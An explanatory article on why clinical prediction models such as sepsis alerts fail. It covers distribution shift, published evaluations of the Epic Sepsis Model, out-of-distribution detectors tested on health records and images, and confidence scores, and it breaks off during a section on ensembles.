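# Detecting when a clinical machine learning model will fail, and acting safely on its explanations

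## What a clinical prediction model is and how it comes to fail

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that uses patient data, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results or the pixels of a scan, to estimate something the clinician does not yet know, for example whether the patient has a disease or how likely the patient is to get worse in the next few hours. Hospitals use these models to help read X-rays, rank emergency patients by urgency and warn of complications. The US Food and Drug Administration had 1,016 AI-enabled medical devices on its list by March 2025, according to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how medical AI loses accuracy after installation. A failing model is usually hard to notice because it still returns estimates in the usual format and at the usual speed, and nothing on the screen shows which ones are wrong.

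A hypothetical sepsis alert in an emergency department will serve as an example. Sepsis is a runaway response to infection that damages the organs. Prompt antibiotics and fluids lower the death rate, so hospitals want to find it early. The alert's developers collect the records of 200,000 past visits. Each record contains inputs, such as age, temperature, heart rate, blood pressure, white cell count and lactate, and a label for whether the patient turned out to have sepsis. Training adjusts the model's internal weights so that its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The developers then test the finished model on visits they kept out of training, which is called internal validation. External validation repeats the test at a hospital that supplied no training data, where the patients, laboratory and staff habits differ.

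Once the hospital switches the model on, the program calculates a new score from 0 to 100 for every patient every 15 minutes. When a score reaches the alert threshold, a cut-off the hospital chooses, a warning appears on the clinician's screen. Commercial sepsis alerts work the same way. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) examines a system in which a higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis.

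### How well an alert performs

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis for whom the alert fires. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis for whom it does not fire. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, and raising it does the reverse. When an alert fires, a doctor wants to know how likely the patient is to have sepsis, which neither number measures directly. That probability is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are for patients with sepsis.

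The usual summary of a model's performance across all possible thresholds is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate (one minus specificity) as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) defines the area as the probability that a patient with the disease gets a higher score than a patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1 and a coin flip has 0.5. Because the AUROC compares one sick patient with one healthy patient at a time, it doesn't reflect how common the disease is, which heavily affects the predictive value.

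Suppose the invented alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%, and 10,000 patients visit the department.

| | 5% have sepsis | 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 500 | 200 |
| True alerts (80% of them) | 400 | 160 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 40 |
| Patients without sepsis | 9,500 | 9,800 |
| False alerts (15% of them) | 1,425 | 1,470 |
| Positive predictive value | 22% | 10% |

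With prevalence *p*, the predictive value is (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)). The model is the same in both columns, but an alert in the second is less than half as likely to be correct. The staff would have trouble noticing, since the number of alerts only falls from 1,825 to 1,630.

The two columns are well within the range seen in practice. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found sepsis rates from 2.2% to 7.1% at four US health systems. The example assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes, but in practice they often don't. In Tuttle and colleagues' study, sepsis was ten times as common in people over 69 as in people under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%). Yet the predictive value was lower in the older group (13.7% against 22.9%),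 because specificity was 67.8% in that group and 99.2% in the younger one. If sensitivity and specificity had been the same in both groups, the arithmetic above would have given the older group a much higher predictive value.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Guan and colleagues classify shifts by which part of the data changes, writing *X* for the inputs and *Y* for the outcome.

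In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, *P(X)*, changes while their relation to the outcome, *P(Y|X)*, stays the same. For example, a nursing home opens near the hospital and the department sees many more patients over 80, but an 85-year-old with a given set of readings is exactly as likely to have sepsis as before. In imaging, the most common cause is equipment. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, list several things that vary, including the acquisition protocol, image quality and the direction in which the X-ray beam passes through the chest. They also list differences between patients, as when a model for adult chest X-rays is given a child's.

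In label shift, the prevalence *P(Y)* changes, but the distribution of features among sick patients and among healthy ones, *P(X|Y)*, stays the same. The table above shows this shift alone, and an outbreak moves prevalence in the opposite direction. The model still ranks patients as well as before, but its risk estimates are no longer accurate. For example, Guan and colleagues note that a model from a hospital with a 10% sepsis rate may underestimate risk at a hospital where the rate is 20%.

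Concept shift is more troublesome. It is a change in *P(Y|X)*, meaning that the same readings no longer carry the same risk. If ambulance crews began giving antibiotics on the way to hospital, patients who arrived with fever and low blood pressure would develop sepsis less often than similar patients in the old records did. Changing the definition of a disease has a similar effect, even when the patients stay the same. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, scored 198,494 hospital encounters with one model and checked the scores against three definitions in current American use. Under the three definitions, sepsis occurred in 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.9% of encounters, and the AUROC was 0.94, 0.85 and 0.89, respectively.

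A model can also fail when only the recording of the data changes. If a laboratory switches its lactate reports from millimoles per litre to milligrams per decilitre, every value rises about ninefold, and patients throughout the department appear critically ill. Missing tests cause subtler problems. In 2026, Wong and colleagues tested a commercial model whose developer advises hospitals to discard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. That rule excluded 9.8% to 30.1% of patients with sepsis, depending on the site. If a hospital's laboratory slowed down, the model would therefore cover fewer patients, even though neither it nor the patients had changed.

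In practice, different kinds of shift tend to occur together. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of seven models for acute kidney injury in which both the event rate and the relation between inputs and outcome changed. The models kept ranking patients about as well as before, but their predicted risks drifted away from the observed rates.

A model can also be flawed from the start. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that happens to accompany the disease in the training data but is not part of it. Some chest X-ray models for COVID-19, for example, relied on traces of where the image came from. A sepsis alert could similarly rely on the doctor's behaviour, since patients who have just received antibiotics for suspected sepsis are fairly likely to have it.

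### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-documented case is the Epic Sepsis Model, a sepsis alert released in 2018 by Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software to hospitals. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. The model is a penalized logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum of inputs fitted with a penalty that discourages large weights. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

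Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked that figure on University of Michigan patients in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covers 38,455 hospitalizations, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the alert fired for 18% of all hospitalized patients but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Of the patients with an alert, 12% had sepsis. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it flagged had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 patients with an alert.

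Epic disputed the result in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to screen broadly, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital should do first. It also counted the 183 patients as a success, since clinicians might otherwise have missed them. Epic's point about the threshold is fair with respect to the number of alerts, but a higher threshold would have missed even more than two-thirds of the cases. Changing the threshold also would not improve the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

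Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, gave a better explanation of the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. He thought the two sides had measured different things, not that Epic had got its analysis wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Later work elsewhere supports the lower figure. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies of the model, with 922,754 patients, and found an AUROC of 0.65. The AUROC also varied between hospitals, from 0.54 to 0.72 across the nine in one of those studies.

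Singh's remark about timing led to a stricter test. If a model's inputs include a doctor's orders, some of its apparent skill may come from the doctor's existing suspicion of sepsis, a problem known as label leakage. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the model on 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations, counting only the scores from before a given moment. The last row below includes only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

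| Scores counted | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. Part of the fall occurs because there is less data early in a stay. To estimate how much, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinician orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So scarce data probably accounts for a good share of the decline and leakage for some of the rest. Epic's spokesperson replied, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that other organizations had published on the model's positive effect on patients.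 Dutta and colleagues found one such study, a before-and-after comparison with 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital, and judged it to be at high risk of bias.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, a gradient-boosted tree model (a large set of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) that hospitals can retrain on their own records. It clearly performs better than the original. In a safety-net hospital's emergency department, a 2025 evaluation by Currey and Tarabichi found an AUROC of 0.90 for the new version and 0.77 for the old one. In a 2026 study of 227,091 encounters, Wong and colleagues found 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one on the same patients. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the new version's alerts were still false. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site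 and 37 at another, so one copied from a neighbouring hospital could be badly off.

It is less clear whether the new version still relies on clinicians' suspicion. Wong and colleagues found only a small drop in performance when they counted only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, but their alert was live and may have prompted some of the orders that define sepsis. Dutta and colleagues ran the model silently, so clinicians did not see its scores, and reported no significant loss in performance before treatment. But in their results, the AUROC for one definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. That cut-off matters because lactate was the first sign of treatment in 47% of sepsis cases in Kamran and colleagues' data, more than any other order.

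A model's measured performance also depends on how its predictions are scored. In a preprint from one hospital system, Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version without local retraining at three hospitals near Boston. They first gave each hospitalization a single score, using the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86. When they judged the scores hour by hour, as a clinician on shift would see them, it was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The first method leaves out false alarms that occur long before a patient develops sepsis. It also benefits from the short stays of patients without sepsis (a median of 4.7 hours, against 6.8 days for patients with sepsis), which leave little time for a false alarm. Studies of locally trained versions report hourly or similar figures well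 above 0.62, so the lack of retraining may explain part of the gap.

### Five questions to keep apart

A hospital that runs a sepsis alert faces five separate questions, and answering one leaves the others open. The first is whether an input is unfamiliar. A 101-year-old patient may resemble nobody in the training data and still get a sound score. The second is whether a prediction is wrong, and many wrong scores belong to ordinary patients. The third is whether the model has become worse, which has to be judged over thousands of visits. A fall in prevalence can make an alert half as useful even if none of the patients are unusual. The fourth is what the model's explanation means. If the screen lists an antibiotic order as the main reason for a high score, the order may reflect the doctor's suspicions more than the patient's condition. The fifth is what the clinician should do. If the patient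 is already on antibiotics, there may be nothing to change, even when the score is correct and the explanation is accurate.

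## Unfamiliar inputs and how they are detected

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike those in the model's training data, whether or not the model gets it right. Some OOD inputs are far from anything in that data. For example, a technician might send a knee X-ray to a model for chest X-rays, or a laboratory might start reporting glucose in millimoles per litre when the model was trained on milligrams per decilitre, so that a normal 100 arrives as 5.6. Others are much more like the training data, such as a child's X-ray sent to a model for adults, or the record of a patient whose disease is absent from the training data. No sharp border separates near from far, and published results depend heavily on how far the test cases are from the training data.

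Almost every patient differs from the training data in some way, so the definition needs a limit. Hong and colleagues count a difference only if it is relevant to the model's task. A new background is irrelevant to a program that names the object in the foreground, but it matters to one that names the scene. They also distinguish OOD detection from two related tasks. Anomaly detection in medical imaging usually means the diagnostic task of finding disease in a scan, while an OOD detector checks whether the scan is suitable for another model. Uncertainty estimation also covers cases where the input is familiar but ambiguous. For example, any model will be uncertain about a patient whose readings fit both sepsis and simple dehydration, even if the training data contain thousands of similar patients.

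### How a detector scores an input

A detector computes a novelty score for each input and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. One simple score is the distance from the average of the training data. Because medical readings tend to rise and fall together, the distance has to take correlation into account. The Mahalanobis distance does this:

*D*²(*x*) = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

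Here *x* is the patient's list of readings, *μ* is the list of averages in the training data, and *Σ* is the covariance matrix, which records how much each reading varies and how the readings vary together. For two readings *a* and *b*, measured in standard deviations from their averages and with correlation *ρ*, the formula becomes

*D*² = (*a*² − 2*ρab* + *b*²) / (1 − *ρ*²)

Suppose the two readings are systolic and diastolic blood pressure, with averages of 130 and 75, standard deviations of 20 and 12, and a correlation of 0.8. A patient with 160/93 is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both, so *D*² = (2.25 − 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 2.5. A patient with 160/57 is 1.5 standard deviations above average on systolic and 1.5 below on diastolic, so *D*² = (2.25 + 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 22.5. If the pressures follow a normal distribution, 99% of patients have a squared distance below 9.2, so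 a detector with that cutoff flags 160/57 and passes 160/93. Checking each reading separately would pass both patients, since about 13% of people are at least 1.5 standard deviations from the average on any one reading. Stiff arteries produce the flagged pattern in many older people, so a flag doesn't necessarily mean that somebody mistyped the reading.

With neural networks, the detector usually applies the formula to the activations in the last hidden layer, the numbers the network uses to make its final decision. *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Berger, Paschali and colleagues, 2021) tested a version in which each diagnosis has its own centre *μ* and the score is the distance to the nearest centre.

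Measuring distance from a single centre can miss unfamiliar patients when the training data fall into separate groups. For example, a hospital's training data might contain equal numbers of newborns, weighing about 3.5 kg, and adults, weighing 50 to 100 kg with an average of 75 kg. A 39 kg schoolchild is almost exactly at the overall average weight, so the Mahalanobis distance is close to zero, even though the nearest patient in the training data is 11 kg heavier. A nearest-neighbour detector avoids this mistake by measuring the distance to the most similar training patients, for example the nearest ten.

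Reconstruction detectors compress each input into a few numbers, rebuild it from them and measure the error. The usual tool is an autoencoder, a neural network trained to do this, so that it rebuilds familiar patients well and unfamiliar ones badly. A minimal version for the two blood pressures would keep only the average of the standardised values. From (1.5, 1.5) it keeps 1.5 and rebuilds both values exactly. From (1.5, −1.5) it keeps 0, rebuilds (0, 0) and has a squared error of 4.5. But it also rebuilds (10, 10) exactly, although that is a blood pressure of 330/195, for which the Mahalanobis formula gives 111. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues, 2021) points out a practical advantage of reconstruction, which is that staff can check which reading had the largest error and so learn why the detector flagged the patient.

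Density models estimate how common each combination of readings is and flag the rare ones. A normalizing flow, for instance, learns a reversible transformation *g* that turns the training data into a standard bell-shaped distribution *p*_Z. The density of an input is then *p*(*x*) = *p*_Z(*g*(*x*)) · |det ∂*g*/∂*x*|, where the last factor corrects for how *g* stretches or squeezes the space around *x*. However, density depends on the scale used for each reading. Suppose the density is 0.40 at a lactate of 1 and 0.12 at a lactate of 4. If the developers switch to the natural logarithm of lactate, each density is multiplied by the lactate value, giving 0.40 and 0.48. The change of scale alone makes the patient with a lactate of 4 count as the more typical of the two.

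The detectors that need the least computation use the classifier's own output. A softmax function turns a network's raw outputs, or logits, into probabilities that add up to 1, and the detector treats a low top probability as a sign of an unfamiliar input. (The top probability can also be used separately to predict errors on familiar inputs.) This method can fail because many classifiers become more certain as an input moves away from the training data. For example, a sepsis model whose logit is −3 + 0.5 × lactate gives a 12% chance of sepsis at a lactate of 2, so its top probability is 88%, for no sepsis. If a unit error turns the 2 into 18, the model gives a 99.8% chance of sepsis, and the detector rates the faulty input as more familiar than the correct one.

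Several refinements aim to fix this. The energy score, −*T* log Σ exp(*f*ᵢ/*T*), combines all the logits *f*ᵢ without converting them to probabilities, using a temperature *T* to adjust their spread. ODIN alters the input very slightly to make the classifier more confident, on the assumption that confidence will rise more for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones. Gram-matrix detectors check whether the correlations between the network's internal features stay within the range found in the training data.

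Every detection score needs a threshold, which researchers often set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. Among 10,000 patients in the invented emergency department, that threshold would flag about 500 familiar ones. If 50 patients are unfamiliar and the detector catches 45 of them, only about one flag in twelve is correct. Benchmarks rarely show this because their test sets contain a far larger share of unfamiliar inputs than a hospital would normally receive.

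### Tests on health records

In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) compared 24 detectors on two public collections of intensive-care records, eICU (54,826 patients) and MIMIC-IV (18,180 patients). They describe a 2020 study by Ulmer and colleagues, who concluded that the problem was far from solved, as one of the first such comparisons. For the far cases, Azizmalayeri and colleagues built detectors on one collection and tested them on patients from the other. For the near cases, they split a single collection, for example by ethnicity or by the unit that first admitted the patient. Each AUROC in the table is the probability that an unfamiliar patient gets a higher novelty score than a familiar one. The last three detectors in the table used a residual network trained to predict death in hospital.

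| Detector | eICU: patients from MIMIC-IV | eICU: other ethnic groups | MIMIC-IV: patients from eICU | MIMIC-IV: other admitting units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.965 | 0.551 | 0.998 | 0.794 |
| Normalizing flow | 1.000 | 0.611 | 0.874 | 0.318 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.969 | 0.584 | 0.997 | 0.740 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.912 | 0.592 | 0.930 | 0.577 |
| Top softmax probability | 0.636 | 0.513 | 0.195 | 0.650 |

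The best detectors separated the two collections almost perfectly, but they may have picked up traces of the different software the researchers used to prepare each collection. The detectors did much worse on near cases. When the familiar patients were those over 70 and the unfamiliar ones were younger, no detector scored above 0.57 in either collection. It's hard to say how bad that is, because a 69-year-old and a 71-year-old may have much the same readings. Azizmalayeri and colleagues suggest that this overlap explains some of the poor scores.

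Overlap can't explain the poor results in another test from the same benchmark, which imitates a recording error by multiplying one reading by 10, 100 or 1,000. On eICU, the AUROC of the local outlier factor, a detector that compares the density of data around a patient with the density around that patient's nearest neighbours, rose from 0.844 to 0.905 as the error grew. The AUROC of a plain neural network's top softmax probability fell from 0.405 to 0.142 because the network was overconfident on the corrupted inputs. A transformer, a newer network design, was less prone to this overconfidence, but its softmax score reached an AUROC of only 0.713 for the largest errors.

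For the mildest error in that test, the best AUROCs were only 0.844 and 0.784 in the two collections. That error is close in size to the ninefold jump in lactate values when a laboratory switches from mmol/L to mg/dL. A normal lactate of 1.2 becomes about 11, a value that a patient in shock could really have in the original units. So even a large unit error can produce a near case for a detector that checks one patient at a time. Tests on whole batches of patients are more likely to catch it.

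A hospital probably wouldn't want a flag for every patient under 70 anyway. In 2021, Zadorozhny and colleagues proposed checks closer to clinical practice, using three kinds of patients the model is not meant for: those outside its fixed entry criteria, such as age; those outside criteria that change during a stay, such as treatment; and those with a new or rare disease. If the excluded records contain too few such patients, developers can withhold a group from training and see whether the detector flags it. Clinicians should also inspect the highest-scoring patients and check whether the readings behind their scores make medical sense.

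They applied the checks at an Amsterdam intensive-care unit, where the model predicted readmission or death after discharge. They treated patients on their last day in the unit as familiar. As expected, all but one of the six detectors gave higher scores to patients who were further from discharge. A normalizing flow was nearly perfect at detecting patients four or five days from discharge. For patients with COVID-19, it reached an AUROC above 0.90, while the autoencoders scored a little over 0.70. However, a normalizing flow scored only 0.318 on one of the splits in the table above, so a good result at one hospital is weak evidence that a detector will work at another.

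If an outcome is rare in the training data, a density model may treat new patients with that outcome as unfamiliar. For a sepsis alert, with sepsis in 5% of visits, the detector could flag as unfamiliar the patients the alert is meant to find. Developers can check for this by comparing the novelty scores of past patients with and without sepsis.

### Tests on images, sounds and motion sensors

Berger and colleagues first compared detectors on a standard test, in which a classifier trained on pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles received photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar inputs. They then compared them on chest X-rays. One classifier had learned to distinguish an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung, and its unfamiliar inputs were images of fractures. Another had learned to distinguish lung opacity (a hazy area on the image) from fluid around the lung, and its unfamiliar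 inputs were images of fractures and of pneumonia.

| Detector (AUROC) | Everyday pictures | X-rays: fractures | X-rays: fractures and pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.939 | 0.678 | 0.458 |
| Averaged ensemble of networks | 0.960 | 0.704 | 0.445 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.984 | 0.580 | 0.526 |
| ODIN | 0.964 | 0.841 | 0.862 |

The Mahalanobis distance was the best detector for everyday pictures but the worst for fractures. Berger and colleagues suspected that it did poorly because the X-ray network has so many activations, but reducing the number made the results slightly worse. A map of the activations offered a better explanation. The everyday pictures formed tight, separate clusters, whereas the fractures lay among the two familiar diagnoses. ODIN separated the groups and did well on both sets of X-rays, but it hasn't done as well on patient records. In the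 MIMIC-IV test with patients from eICU, ODIN on the residual network scored 0.196, almost the same as the plain softmax probability.

Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, studied models that ordinary people might use on a phone. A skin-lesion classifier labelled every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion, and the Mahalanobis distance caught nearly all of those photographs (AUROC 0.9998). On skin images from another collection, the classifier's accuracy fell from 92% to 74%. With the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar images, the Mahalanobis distance flagged only 10% of the new ones and a Gram-matrix detector 26%. A lung-sound model's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 2.1% on recordings from a different stethoscope, of which the Mahalanobis distance flagged 46% and the Gram-matrix detector 42%. Energy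 scores, used without retraining the network, detected unfamiliar inputs poorly in most of the tests.

The same two detectors did catch some near cases, flagging at least 98% of the motion recordings in which healthy people imitated the tremor of Parkinson's disease. But in both the skin and lung-sound tests, the model's accuracy clearly dropped, and most of the inputs that caused the drop passed as familiar.

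### New hospitals and foundation models

These older tests treat a new source of data and a new disease as the same kind of problem, but a hospital usually wants a detector to accept the new source and flag the new disease. For example, the detector should let a pneumonia model read scans of ordinary pneumonia from a neighbouring hospital, but flag a disease that none of the model's labels covers. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, studied this distinction for tabular foundation models, which are general-purpose models for data in tables. Such a model, for example TabPFN, makes predictions from labelled example rows supplied with each question, so it needs no retraining for a new task. The paper's main illustration is an online marketplace, where a new seller may offer goods from a known category or an unknown one. In the clinical case, the hospital corresponds to the seller and the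 diagnosis to the category.

Researchers usually split the rows at random, which hides the problem because every source then appears among both the examples and the test rows. When Wu and colleagues instead used known classes from new sources, the AUROC of all eight detectors fell by 5 to 16 points. In a data set of hand gestures, TabPFN's median confidence was 0.98 for known classes from familiar sources, 0.51 for known classes from new sources, and 0.76 for a class missing from the examples. A detector based on confidence would therefore have rejected the known classes from new sources, which it should accept, before the missing class, which it should reject. New sources also reduced performance more for foundation models than for conventional ones. The foundation models' softmax scores lost about 9 points, against 5 for a model built from decision trees and 2 for a trained neural network.

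The proposed remedy needs no unfamiliar data. The program holds out one group of sources at a time and scores its rows using the remaining examples. The held-out rows come from new sources but belong to known classes, so their scores show how acceptable rows from a new source should score. The program then compares each test row with this reference on three distances and on the model's confidence. It gives a distance less weight if that distance systematically ranks new sources as more or less unusual than familiar ones. It gives confidence more weight the more often the model is over 90% confident on the held-out rows. The combined score beat 16 other detectors on 14 tables, with an AUROC 7.4 points above that of a nearest-neighbour detector tuned to tolerate new sources.

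The result comes from a preprint by the method's own developers, and it assumes that future sources will resemble those already sampled. A developer with records from a dozen similar hospitals could use the method fairly safely, but a reference built from two teaching hospitals would provide little information about a rural clinic.

### What no detector can learn

Each of these detectors assumes something about unfamiliar inputs, for instance that they are far from the average, hard to compress or rare. Some assumption is unavoidable. Zadorozhny and colleagues cite a 2021 argument by Zhang and colleagues that no method can detect every possible OOD input, and a hypothetical example shows one reason. Suppose 60% of patients with a new infection have readings with exactly the same distribution as those of familiar patients, and the other 40% look different. A detector that flags 5% of familiar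 patients will also flag 5% of the infected patients who resemble them, or 3% of all infected patients. Even if it flags all the others, it misses 57% of infected patients. A larger network or more records of the same readings would not change this, although a new input such as a virus test could.

Even without any overlap, a detector can miss a new disease. No two patients have identical readings, so a useful detector must accept many combinations that are missing from its training data. The old records can't rule out that the next disease will produce exactly those combinations. Developers can reduce this problem by withholding known diseases from training, as in the Amsterdam checks, but flagging COVID-19 shows only that a detector works for COVID-19.

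### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

A more basic objection is that even a perfect OOD detector would not give clinicians what they need. The argument runs as follows:

1. A clinician needs to know whether a prediction is probably wrong.
2. A novelty score measures how much an input differs from the training data.
3. A model can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one.
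4. A perfect detector will therefore withhold some correct predictions and let some wrong ones through.

A novelty detector can flag a correct prediction and miss a wrong one, as two invented patients show. A woman of 88 with stiff arteries has sepsis from a kidney infection and a blood pressure of 160/57. The sepsis alert correctly gives her a high score because of her fever, heart rate and lactate, but the detector flags her blood pressure as unfamiliar. If the hospital withholds flagged scores, her clinicians won't see the warning. A man of 60 arrives early in the course of sepsis with a temperature of 37.4, a heart rate of 88 and a normal lactate. The alert gives him a low score, and no novelty score computed from these readings could reveal the error, because thousands of healthy patients in the training data had similar ones.

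The value of an OOD detector depends on how many of the model's errors involve unfamiliar patients. With 5% prevalence, the invented alert made 1,525 errors in 10,000 visits, including both false alerts and missed cases. Suppose that 500 of these visits involve unfamiliar patients and that the alert is wrong in 30% of them, roughly twice its overall error rate. A perfect OOD detector would withhold all 500 predictions, which would prevent 150 errors, about a tenth of the total, but also discard 350 correct predictions.

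Defenders can accept all four steps and still argue that unfamiliarity is a useful warning if errors are concentrated among unfamiliar patients. The most detailed evidence comes from Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*. They predicted death within 30 days of a minimally invasive heart-valve replacement, using data from 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals. They tested a model at each hospital after training it on the other four, and used an autoencoder to measure how unfamiliar the test patients were. At all five hospitals, prediction error was markedly higher among the unfamiliar patients. At one, error rose gradually with unfamiliarity and then jumped in the most unfamiliar tenth of patients, which would be a natural place for a threshold. At another, the model did worse than expected even after the researchers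 weighted the patients to match the training data, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation there.

Their use of the Brier score complicates the reply somewhat, because the score tends to be higher in sicker groups even if the predictions are as good as they can be. The score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 for death and 0 for survival. If everyone in a group has a 3% risk and the model predicts exactly that, the expected score is 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.029. At a correctly predicted 10%, it is 0.09. If the unfamiliar patients were also more likely to die, part of the increase in error would come from their higher risk rather than from worse predictions. Azizmalayeri's doctoral thesis, *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI* (2026), reports that predictions were also worse for unfamiliar patients in two other uses,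 comparing the quality of intensive-care units and predicting falls. This could distort a unit's quality rating or send fall prevention to the wrong people.

Another reply is that detecting an unfamiliar diagnosis also detects an error if the model can't give that diagnosis. For example, a classifier that can only answer "enlarged heart" or "collapsed lung" will be wrong about any patient whose only problem is a fracture. This argument is weaker for a sepsis alert, because a patient with an unfamiliar tropical fever may not have sepsis, and a low score would then be correct.

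A hospital may also have reason not to rely on a prediction even if it turns out to be right. Validation measures accuracy on patients like those in the test data, so the hospital has no measured error rate for a patient unlike any of them, and a cautious doctor may reasonably want to know that. Telling the doctor this seems the most defensible use of a novelty score, but the message on the screen should then be that the model has not been tested on such patients, not that its prediction is wrong.

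The wording can also mislead in the other direction. Park and colleagues converted novelty scores to a 0–100 scale, called the result a confidence score and showed it to 192 people recruited online, alongside simulated test results. High scores increased participants' trust in a result and their willingness to base a medical decision on it. But the lung-sound model in the same work was wrong on 21.5% of recordings of the familiar kind, so a high score would often have accompanied a wrong answer.

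## Wrong predictions on familiar inputs: confidence and calibration

A model can make most of its errors on ordinary patients because most patients are ordinary. In the invented emergency department, unfamiliar patients accounted for about a tenth of the sepsis alert's errors, so a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss the other 1,375 errors. Finding those errors requires failure detection, which means predicting that the model's output for a particular case is probably wrong. The usual tool is a confidence score, a number given to each prediction to rank predictions by how likely they are to be right. A hospital can then send the lowest-scoring cases to a clinician.

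### Ambiguous data and too little data

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguous data, where patients with the same readings can have different outcomes. More records of the same kind won't reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data, and it shrinks as developers collect more records.

Suppose a new patient's readings match those of 1,000 past patients, 300 of whom had sepsis. The estimated risk is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 33%. The estimate is precise, but nobody can tell from these readings whether this patient has sepsis, though a further test might show it. If the readings match only 10 past patients, 3 of whom had sepsis, the estimate is again 30%, but the interval is 7% to 65%, and more records would narrow it.

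Ambiguity limits how well any confidence score can identify wrong predictions. If the model predicts "no sepsis" for all 1,000 patients in the example, it is wrong about 300 of them, and no score computed from their identical readings can separate those 300 from the rest.

### How to compute a confidence score

The easiest score to compute is the softmax probability of the predicted class. With logits *f*, class *c* gets the probability *p*_c = exp(*f*_c) / Σ exp(*f*_j). Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the confidence is 0.67. A variant called DOCTOR adds up the squares of all the probabilities, so it gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0 a higher confidence than 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

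The softmax score can be a misleading measure of confidence when the decision threshold is far from 50%. Suppose a model issues an alert when the predicted risk reaches 15%. Its confidence in the decision to alert is 0.16 for a patient at 16% risk, while its confidence in the decision not to alert is 0.86 for a patient at 14%, although both patients are borderline. For such a model, distance from the threshold is a more sensible confidence score.

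Dropout sampling uses a feature of training. While a network trains, dropout switches off a random share of its units at each step, so that it doesn't come to depend on any one of them. Developers normally turn dropout off when training ends. In dropout sampling they leave it on, and the program runs the same patient through the network perhaps ten times, getting slightly different probabilities each time. The confidence is the average probability of the predicted class, or the negative entropy of the averaged probabilities. (Entropy is highest when the classes are equally likely.)

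An ensemble consists of several networks that start training from different random weights, and the program averages their outputs. The networks tend to disagree where data are scarce, so an ensemble can roughly separate the two kinds of uncertainty:

*H*(average prediction) = average of *H*(each prediction) + disagreement

Here *H* is the entropy, the average on the right stands for ambiguity, and the disagreement stands for lack of data. If two networks both give a 50% chance of sepsis, the total is 1 bit, all of it ambiguity. If one gives 5% and the other 95%, the average prediction is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but 0.71 bits of it are disagreement.

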